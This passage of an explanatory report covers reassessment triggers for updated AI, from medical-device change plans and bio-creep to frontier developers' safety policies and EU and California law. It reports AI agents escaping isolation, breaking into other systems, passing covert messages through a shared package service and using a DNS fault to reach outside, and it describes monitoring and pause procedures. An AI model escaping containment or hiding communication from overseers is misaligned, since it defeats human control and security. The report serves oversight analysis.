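A plan can also allow different versions in different places. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should reflect the version each site uses. In the ventilator scenario, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular disorder, checks it against their outcomes and complications, and installs it only at the relevant sites.

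Local versions may suit each hospital's patients better, but each one is a separate policy with its own failure probability. A hospital with 200 unstable episodes a year could not have shown within a year that the retrained monitor was good enough. Pooling results from 50 such hospitals would provide 10,000 episodes, but the resulting estimate would be an average over 50 versions, just as Waymo's pooled miles give an average over many releases.

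### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors find it hard to tell IPF from more than 200 related diseases, and some patients need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how the second version performed. Some of the research team work for IMVARIA, the manufacturer.

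Version 1 uses only a chest CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath), and combines the two networks' results. If any of this information is missing, the result comes from version 1 alone.

The plan fixed the criteria in advance:

- Version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1, a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%.
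- Neither figure could be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1's, in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Both versions analysed the same 300 patients from two US centres, of whom 83 had IPF. These were also the patients on whom IMVARIA had originally validated version 1, and none of them was in the training data. Specialists had agreed on each diagnosis, with surgical tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. The results also include a separate analysis of the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind for which doctors are meant to use Fibresolve:

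| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Across all patients, sensitivity changed by +3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and specificity by +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7), so version 2 passed easily.

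It is less certain that version 2 is better. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvements as modest and the versions as statistically indistinguishable.

Testing both versions on the same patients means that any difference in the results must come from the software, so 300 patients can be enough for a useful comparison. But IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had done on this group, and the results would become less reliable if it reused the group for versions 3, 4 and 5. The data also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how either version performs with newer scanners or a changing mix of patients.

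A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that detects 41% of cases, since a new version could miss almost a quarter of those cases and still be within it. Suppose a new version missed five patients that version 1 had detected and detected one that version 1 had missed. It would find 30 of the 83 instead of 34, and by a standard calculation it would just pass the comparison. It would fail the fixed target, because a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 to show a sensitivity above 30% at the 5% level. The fixed target therefore protects sensitivity better than the margin does, and it stays the same however many updates follow.

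### How small accepted losses add up

Suppose a device detects 90% of ill patients, and a rule allows each update to lower this sensitivity by up to one percentage point. The first update can lower it to 89%, the second to 88%, and after twelve monthly updates it can be 78%. Each update follows the rule, but out of 1,000 ill patients the device could then miss 220 instead of 100.

A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment may pass a non-inferiority trial and become the standard for the next trial. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon applied the idea to medical software updates in a paper on approval policies for machine-learning devices.

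A fall to 78% is the worst case, and how close a real device comes to it depends on the test. A version that is a full point worse has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so twelve such versions in a row would almost never get through. Smaller losses pass more easily, and they pass most easily in large tests. Suppose every candidate is half a point less sensitive than the version in use, and the two disagree on 2% of ill patients:

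| Ill patients in each test | Chance that a candidate passes | Average sensitivity after 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 88.8% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 85.2% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 84.0% |

Here, more data lead the test to approve more candidates that perform worse, although more data usually improve a safety test. The test is meant to confirm that each candidate is less than one point worse, and with enough patients it does so nearly every time.

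Although retraining on more data will often improve a device, a manufacturer may have a reason to give up a little sensitivity at each update. The patient monitor's plan rewards fewer false alarms, and the easiest way to reduce them is to sound the alarm less often. If the plan had compared each version with the previous one, the manufacturer could have traded away some sensitivity for fewer false alarms at every update.

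FDA's scenario avoids this by comparing every new version with the original device. In the example with 50,000 patients, the first candidate would pass with a sensitivity of 89.5%. The next, at 89%, would be one point below the original and have at most a 5% chance of passing, and anything worse would have almost no chance. After twelve tests, sensitivity would be 89.5% or 89%, instead of 84%.

A fixed baseline does not protect improvements, though. If the fifth version reaches 95%, the sixth can fall to just above 89% and still pass. Comparing each candidate with the latest version as well as the original, as FDA recommends, slows this decline but does not prevent it, because each version can still lose up to a point until performance reaches the limit set by the original. A stricter rule would raise the baseline whenever a version proves significantly better than the current baseline, and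 never lower it. The device could then lose no more than one point from its best proven result, apart from errors in the tests.

Feng, Emerson and Simon treat approval as a long series of statistical tests and propose two policies for controlling errors. One limits the number of bad approvals, and the other limits their share of all approvals. Both adjust how strict each test is over time, much like the risk budgets described earlier for repeated policy updates. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simpler policies without error control. The two proposed policies limited it and still approved most of the useful updates. These results assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same, which is a strong assumption for a device that hospitals use for years.

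US law also guards against performance declining gradually from one product to the next. Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they have to compare theirs with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version that performs slightly worse therefore can't immediately become the standard for later devices. But once FDA has cleared the updated version in a later application, other manufacturers can use it for comparison, so the standard can still slip.

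### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. It classes many AI medical devices as high-risk, so they must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. An independent organisation called a notified body usually has to take part in the assessment.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) does not count changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

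The EU articles follow the same basic idea as in the US but contain less detail. They don't require a particular kind of test, set a non-inferiority margin or specify which earlier version to use as the baseline. An unplanned update that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 89% might leave the device in compliance, and so might a later update that lowers it to 88%. The rule could therefore allow bio-creep unless the notified body insists on a fixed limit.

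It also does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the requirements for high-risk medical devices by a year, to August 2028. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the European Commission can also limit the Act's requirements where the law on medical devices already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide the details.

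Until then, manufacturers mainly have to follow the Medical Device Regulation, under which a significant change can require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model never changes. The policy in use is then still the one that was originally tested, even if the patients or scanners have changed. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation, and negotiations were still under way in August 2026.

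Other countries may introduce such plans too. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national authorities coordinate their rules, has finalised a document on how to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Changes that nobody planned

Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but criticise their limits. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can predict when applying, and changes to innovative devices are often impossible to predict. It does not suit a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever data it receives, or an agent that searches a medical database that changes daily. They add that, in US manufacturers' experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

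FDA's own scenarios support part of this criticism. The monitor's new ability to predict instability was perhaps its most valuable improvement, but it was the only change the manufacturer could not release under the plan. Fibresolve's update, which did fit its plan, made little measurable difference.

Still, a plan broad enough to cover unforeseen changes would offer patients little protection. FDA could have approved the prediction feature in advance only by accepting a claim and a test that did not exist yet. The manufacturer can still apply for the feature separately, so the plan only delays it. The delay matters most when many useful changes are unpredictable, and in that case a plan may not be worth writing. FDA's guidance mentions strong interest in the plans but does not give the number of devices that have one, so it is hard to judge how often manufacturers find them useful.

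Generative AI adds changes that the manufacturer does not make at all. A company may build a medical chatbot on a general-purpose model from another developer, which then retrains that model. As Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out, the chatbot's medical behaviour can then change without any action by the people who use it. (The EU has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.)

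In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and asked for comments. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agency is considering a range of options for updates, from having the manufacturer only document a change in its own records to requiring FDA's authorisation first. Change control plans are one possible mechanism.

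A plan could work for a chatbot if the manufacturer controls when the chatbot switches to the new model. The manufacturer could keep using the old version while it runs the agreed tests on the new one, and switch only if the new one passes. But if the model's developer replaces the old version without notice, the chatbot's policy changes before the manufacturer can test the new version. The manufacturer would need a contract that keeps the old version available until the tests are finished.

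## Frontier AI models: what triggers a new assessment under company policies and law

A company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's general-purpose model depends on that developer to notice when an update has made the model more dangerous. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, largely follow their own rules on when to reassess a model's risks. Twelve companies have published such rules, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold the companies to account. The rules concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out major cyberattacks or escapes its developer's control.

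METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine state when or how often the developer will evaluate its models. These statements work as reassessment triggers, which are conditions set in advance that require a new safety assessment once they are met.

### Five kinds of trigger

A compute trigger requires a new assessment once the developer has used a certain amount of computing power on further training. The developer can measure this exactly and knows in advance when it will reach the limit. The trigger catches large training runs, which usually bring new abilities, but misses small updates. For example, Llama-2 complied with two thirds of harmful requests after further training on 5,000 maths problems.

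With a time trigger, the developer reassesses the model every few months, whether or not anything has changed. This eventually catches slow changes and changes that nobody thought to look for. But if the interval is six months, an update released at a random time is assessed three months later on average. Cursor could replace Composer more than 400 times in those three months.

Capability triggers call for a new assessment based on what a model can do, such as finding unknown security holes without help. They directly track one of the factors that make misuse dangerous, but they miss a model that has become more willing to help with an attack without becoming better at it. They can also fail if evaluators do not bring out everything the model can do.

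Some triggers depend on how people use the model or what it has access to. The developer might connect it to the internet, let customers fine-tune it or publish its weights. Each of these can raise the risk even if the model's policy stays the same. These triggers miss new uses that customers find for themselves and retraining that leaves the product looking the same.

An incident trigger requires a reassessment after something has gone wrong. It can catch failures that testing missed, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users complained about. But it works only if someone notices the incident, and the first incident involving a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

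### How Anthropic moved from fixed triggers to regular reports

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The early versions combined a compute trigger with a time trigger. METR quotes version 2.2, of May 2025, under which Anthropic first ran a preliminary check on each model. A full assessment followed if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had received one. A model met this standard in either of two cases:

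- Automated tests in risky fields showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both quadruples it. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure the effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the officer responsible for the policy could still order a full assessment.

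The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late in the first year, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic doubled the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This is reasonable, since a hurried test that underestimates a model can be worse than a careful one a few months later.

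A fixed interval allows more change when development speeds up. In the current policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress became twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. It would grow fourfold in less than four months and ninefold by the six-month limit.

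Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced both triggers. Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated AI research than the models in earlier reports.

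Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rewrite. The first is that the overall risk depends on every developer, and if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The second is that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already run into this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded then that the model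 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

One criticism is that Anthropic alone decides what counts as "significantly more capable", whereas outsiders could in principle check a fourfold increase. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is. A second criticism is that Anthropic promised in its earlier policy to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but makes no such promise in the new one for its most ambitious measures. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintains that its commitment to developing AI safely has not changed.

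For stale estimates, the new version has advantages and disadvantages. Version 2.2 asked whether a model had become more capable, but a Risk Report also has to cover how models behave and how well the safeguards work. A fine-tune that weakened refusals would therefore fall within its scope. But suppose Anthropic released the update a day after a report's coverage date. The company could publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so the update could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it. (Anthropic publishes a system card, a document with test results, when it releases a new model, but a small update may not count as one.)

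### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies mainly on measured capability. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

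OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. According to METR, it also covers an existing model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, for example by publishing the weights, to the point that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. It covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI also assesses some smaller releases, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains new assessments in all three areas.

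### Two incidents and two pauses

The year's most serious incident involved an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes it. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages by writing files to a shared service for software packages.

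A trigger tied to release would never have applied to this model. Its size would not have been much of a warning either, because it was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was postponing its largest planned training run. It also introduced a procedure for pausing training in response to incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitoring tools alert several teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The teams must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

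On 20 September another agent got out while working on a training task that involved searching for information. It used a fault in the network's DNS settings (which translate internet names into addresses) to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The job stopped about two and a half hours after that, much longer than the August procedure seems to allow. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and blocked the route in two independent places.

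This repair changed the environment, not the policy. It made the same action less likely to succeed, but gave no reason to think the model would try it less often. If training rewards finding an answer by any available route, a later checkpoint may well look for another way out. OpenAI therefore keeps testing the new barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them.

### Reviews at each stage, and safety cases

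OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards.

The review has to be repeated because each stage depends on different protection:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
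| Research | An isolated system with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code | The model's own behaviour, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' data and tools, including those of hostile users | The model's own behaviour, filters, later investigations |

In research, OpenAI does not yet rely on the model to behave well, so a test result that shows bad behaviour may be acceptable. The same result could be unacceptable once the model can read staff messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that before giving the model this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. If something still goes wrong in research, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

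The three stages base the trigger on access, which would have covered a model like the one in July before anyone decided whether to release it. But a model can also change within a stage. If OpenAI retrains a chatbot that is already public, a rule about moving between stages applies only if the company treats the new version as a new model.

OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

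A safety case makes it easier to see which evidence an update has made stale. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not significantly help a beginner make a biological weapon, and supports this with three findings:

1. The model makes too many mistakes in laboratory planning to be of much use.
2. It refuses 99.7% of dangerous requests.
3. A separate filter blocks 99% of the dangerous answers that it does give.

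The developer then fine-tunes the model on customer-service conversations. The first finding probably still holds, since the new data contain no biology. The second is out of date, because even harmless data can weaken refusals. The third may hold, but only if the new model's dangerous answers resemble the ones the developer used to test the filter. The developer should therefore repeat the refusal test at once and check a sample of answers against the filter, but can leave the laboratory test for later.

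If refusals fall from 99.7% to 84% and the filter still misses 1% of dangerous answers, the share of dangerous requests that get a usable answer rises from 0.003% (0.3% × 1%) to 0.16% (16% × 1%). The filter keeps this share low, but the risk is still more than 50 times as high as before. The safety case has to state in advance which of those figures would be too high.

### Google DeepMind and other companies

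Google DeepMind reassesses a model mainly when its capabilities improve. Under version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and it keeps doing so until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. The company uses automated benchmarks to judge whether a version has improved enough to need a new assessment.

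The policy's stated reason for requiring a new assessment is that a material change in capability may undermine the justification for accepting the risks. A change in behaviour can also do so, yet the policy would not require a new assessment of a version that scores the same on every benchmark but refuses less often.

The policies of Anthropic (since version 3), OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different gaps. Anthropic reports at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed, but an unremarkable update may wait months before a report covers it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reassess risk after a single release, but mainly if it brings more capability. OpenAI also lists changes in access as a trigger, and it has the most detailed rules for models still in training.

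Some companies combine several triggers. Microsoft looks for signs of dangerous capabilities during training, before release and at least every six months. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. It treats computing power as a possible indicator of performance.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet these duties, describes two levels of testing.

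The lighter level consists of quick evaluations, which can be automatic. Each developer chooses the "trigger points" for them and has to justify its choice. A trigger point can depend on:

- how much time has passed
- the compute used for training, or the compute the model uses when it answers
- the stage of development
- who has access to the model
- the model's affordances, such as its tools and permissions

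If these evaluations, post-release monitoring or incident reports give reason for concern, the developer has to test more widely or more deeply, or repeat the full assessment.

In the full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do this before the model goes on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

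The developer records the result in a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If a deliberate change to the model undermines the justification, the developer must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models on the market, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Code and Californian law, exempts a model from the six-month update if its capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". The first exemption depends only on capabilities, so a model that had become more willing to help attackers, but no more able to, could qualify. OpenAI would then have to rely on the general rule about a justification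 that no longer holds.

A developer judges whether a model is similarly safe or safer by comparing it with a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability, the developer must foresee no new ways it could cause serious harm, and the models must have no known differences that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies can also skip testing by independent outside evaluators.

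This exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper copy of an assessed model but riskier for a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning may weaken refusals without changing benchmark scores, and the developer can't know about a difference it hasn't tested for. The choice of reference model also matters. If each version becomes the reference for the next, small declines can add up, a problem known as bio-creep that also affects medical devices.

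Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that a developer has to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses may also call for a review of the developer's whole safety framework, which the developer must review at least once a year in any case.

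These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When someone else modifies the model

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The company then has a provider's duties under the EU AI Act.

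Suppose the original model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter and token:

- **Original training:** 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations.
- **Threshold:** a third of that, or 10^26 operations. This corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens.
- **A small fine-tune:** 5,000 examples of 500 tokens are 2.5 million tokens, so it takes 6 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^6 = 1.5 × 10^19 operations.

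The fine-tune would have to use almost seven million times as much compute to reach the threshold. If the company does not know how much compute the original took, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 operations, which is still more than 200,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune.

Frequent retraining could eventually reach the threshold if the updates count together. A company that trained this model on two billion tokens every five hours would need almost five years to reach it.

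The threshold does have a purpose. Thousands of businesses fine-tune models, and it would make little sense to demand a full assessment of catastrophic risks from a shop that teaches a chatbot its returns policy. A modification that takes a third of the original compute is close to building a new model. But the threshold measures how much work the company put in, and the experiments with fine-tuning showed that this says little about how much the model's behaviour has changed. (The EU rule on "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, which covers many medical devices, does consider the effect of a change.)

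### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26 threshold.

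A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. METR quotes the report's required contents, which include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

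The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer can therefore choose a definition based on capability, which would exclude most changes in behaviour. But the framework is public and the developer must by law comply with it, so an outsider can check whether a particular release should have had a report.

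The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not have required a report on that ground, however many people it affected.

### One small fine-tune under every rule

Suppose the developer of the one-trillion-parameter model fine-tunes it on 5,000 customer-service conversations a month after its last full assessment. The new version scores no higher on any capability test, but it answers 16% of requests for help with dangerous biology, up from 0.3%. Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose by about as much after training on everyday instructions. The developer offers the new version to the same customers with the same tools, and nobody has reported an incident.

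| Rule | New assessment required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No | Almost no extra compute, and only a month of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Not yet | No more capable, so it waits for the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably not | No gain in capability and no change in access |
| OpenAI, reviews between stages | Unclear | Depends on whether the update counts as a new model |
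| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if OpenAI notices | The basis for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No | No new capabilities or better performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer notices | The justification is materially undermined |
| EU compute guideline | No | The fine-tune is far below a third of the original compute |
| SB 53 | Unclear | Depends on the developer's own definition |

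(The compute guideline matters only if another company does the fine-tuning, since the original developer is already the provider.)

Only two of the nine rules clearly require a new assessment, and both depend on the developer noticing the change. A developer that runs no refusal test after the update has no "reasonable grounds to believe" that anything is wrong. Developers also have a reason to skip the test, because the result may force them to delay the release and repeat the assessment. The Code partly counters this incentive by making developers justify their trigger points and monitor their models after release, but a developer could still choose trigger points that a fine-tune of this size would never reach.

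The gap is larger if a customer does the fine-tuning. The customer uses far less compute than the threshold, so it does not become the provider. The original developer may have assessed the risks once, when it first let customers fine-tune the model, but it is unlikely to repeat a full assessment for each customer's version, so a single old estimate could end up being applied to thousands of policies.

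The table would look different for another update. If the developer had connected the model to the internet instead, the rules on access would have required OpenAI to consider a new assessment, but the compute rules would still not have applied. If the new version had helped someone carry out an attack, the incident rules would have applied, but only after the harm was done. No single kind of trigger covers all these cases, so it makes sense for a developer to combine several kinds.

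### Is constant retesting workable?

Developers object that frequent reassessment would keep their safety staff busy with redundant documents. A full assessment of a frontier model can involve laboratory experts, outside evaluators and weeks of work. If each assessment took a team six weeks and the developer released 100 updates a year, fully assessing every update would take the team 600 weeks. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval shows that even a few assessments a year can lead to rushed work.

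But none of these rules requires a full assessment of every update. The EU Code allows lighter evaluations that need not meet its usual standards, and lets the developer reuse earlier work that still holds. OpenAI's framework provides only that the company "may" run light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a preliminary check, and Microsoft has a similar first step. Most of these quick checks look for new capabilities, which is a weakness. A developer could, with little effort, add the short safety test suggested earlier for fine-tuned models.

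Suppose the test consists of 45 dangerous requests, and the developer looks more closely whenever the model answers at least two of them:

| True share of dangerous requests answered | Chance that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.3% (no change) | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 16% | 99.6% |

With 100 harmless updates a year, this test would give about one false alarm, and it would almost certainly catch the fine-tune in the example. If there were also five real alarms a year and each alarm took a week to investigate, the developer would spend six weeks investigating them. Two full assessments a year would take another twelve weeks, for a total of 18 weeks of work instead of 600.

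The full assessments are still necessary because 93% of the time the short test would miss an update that raises the risk from 0.3% to 1%. A developer can catch more of these updates by adding up the short-test results of successive versions. If ten versions in a row each answer 1% of dangerous requests, their 450 test requests should produce four or five harmful answers, compared with one or two at the last fully assessed version's rate.

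Covering other kinds of failure, such as help with cyberattacks or attempts to get around a restriction, would take more tests of this kind. If each of ten tests had a false alarm rate of 0.8%, at least one would raise a false alarm after about 8% of updates, or about eight times a year. That would add about seven weeks of investigation a year, which is still far less work than a full assessment each time.
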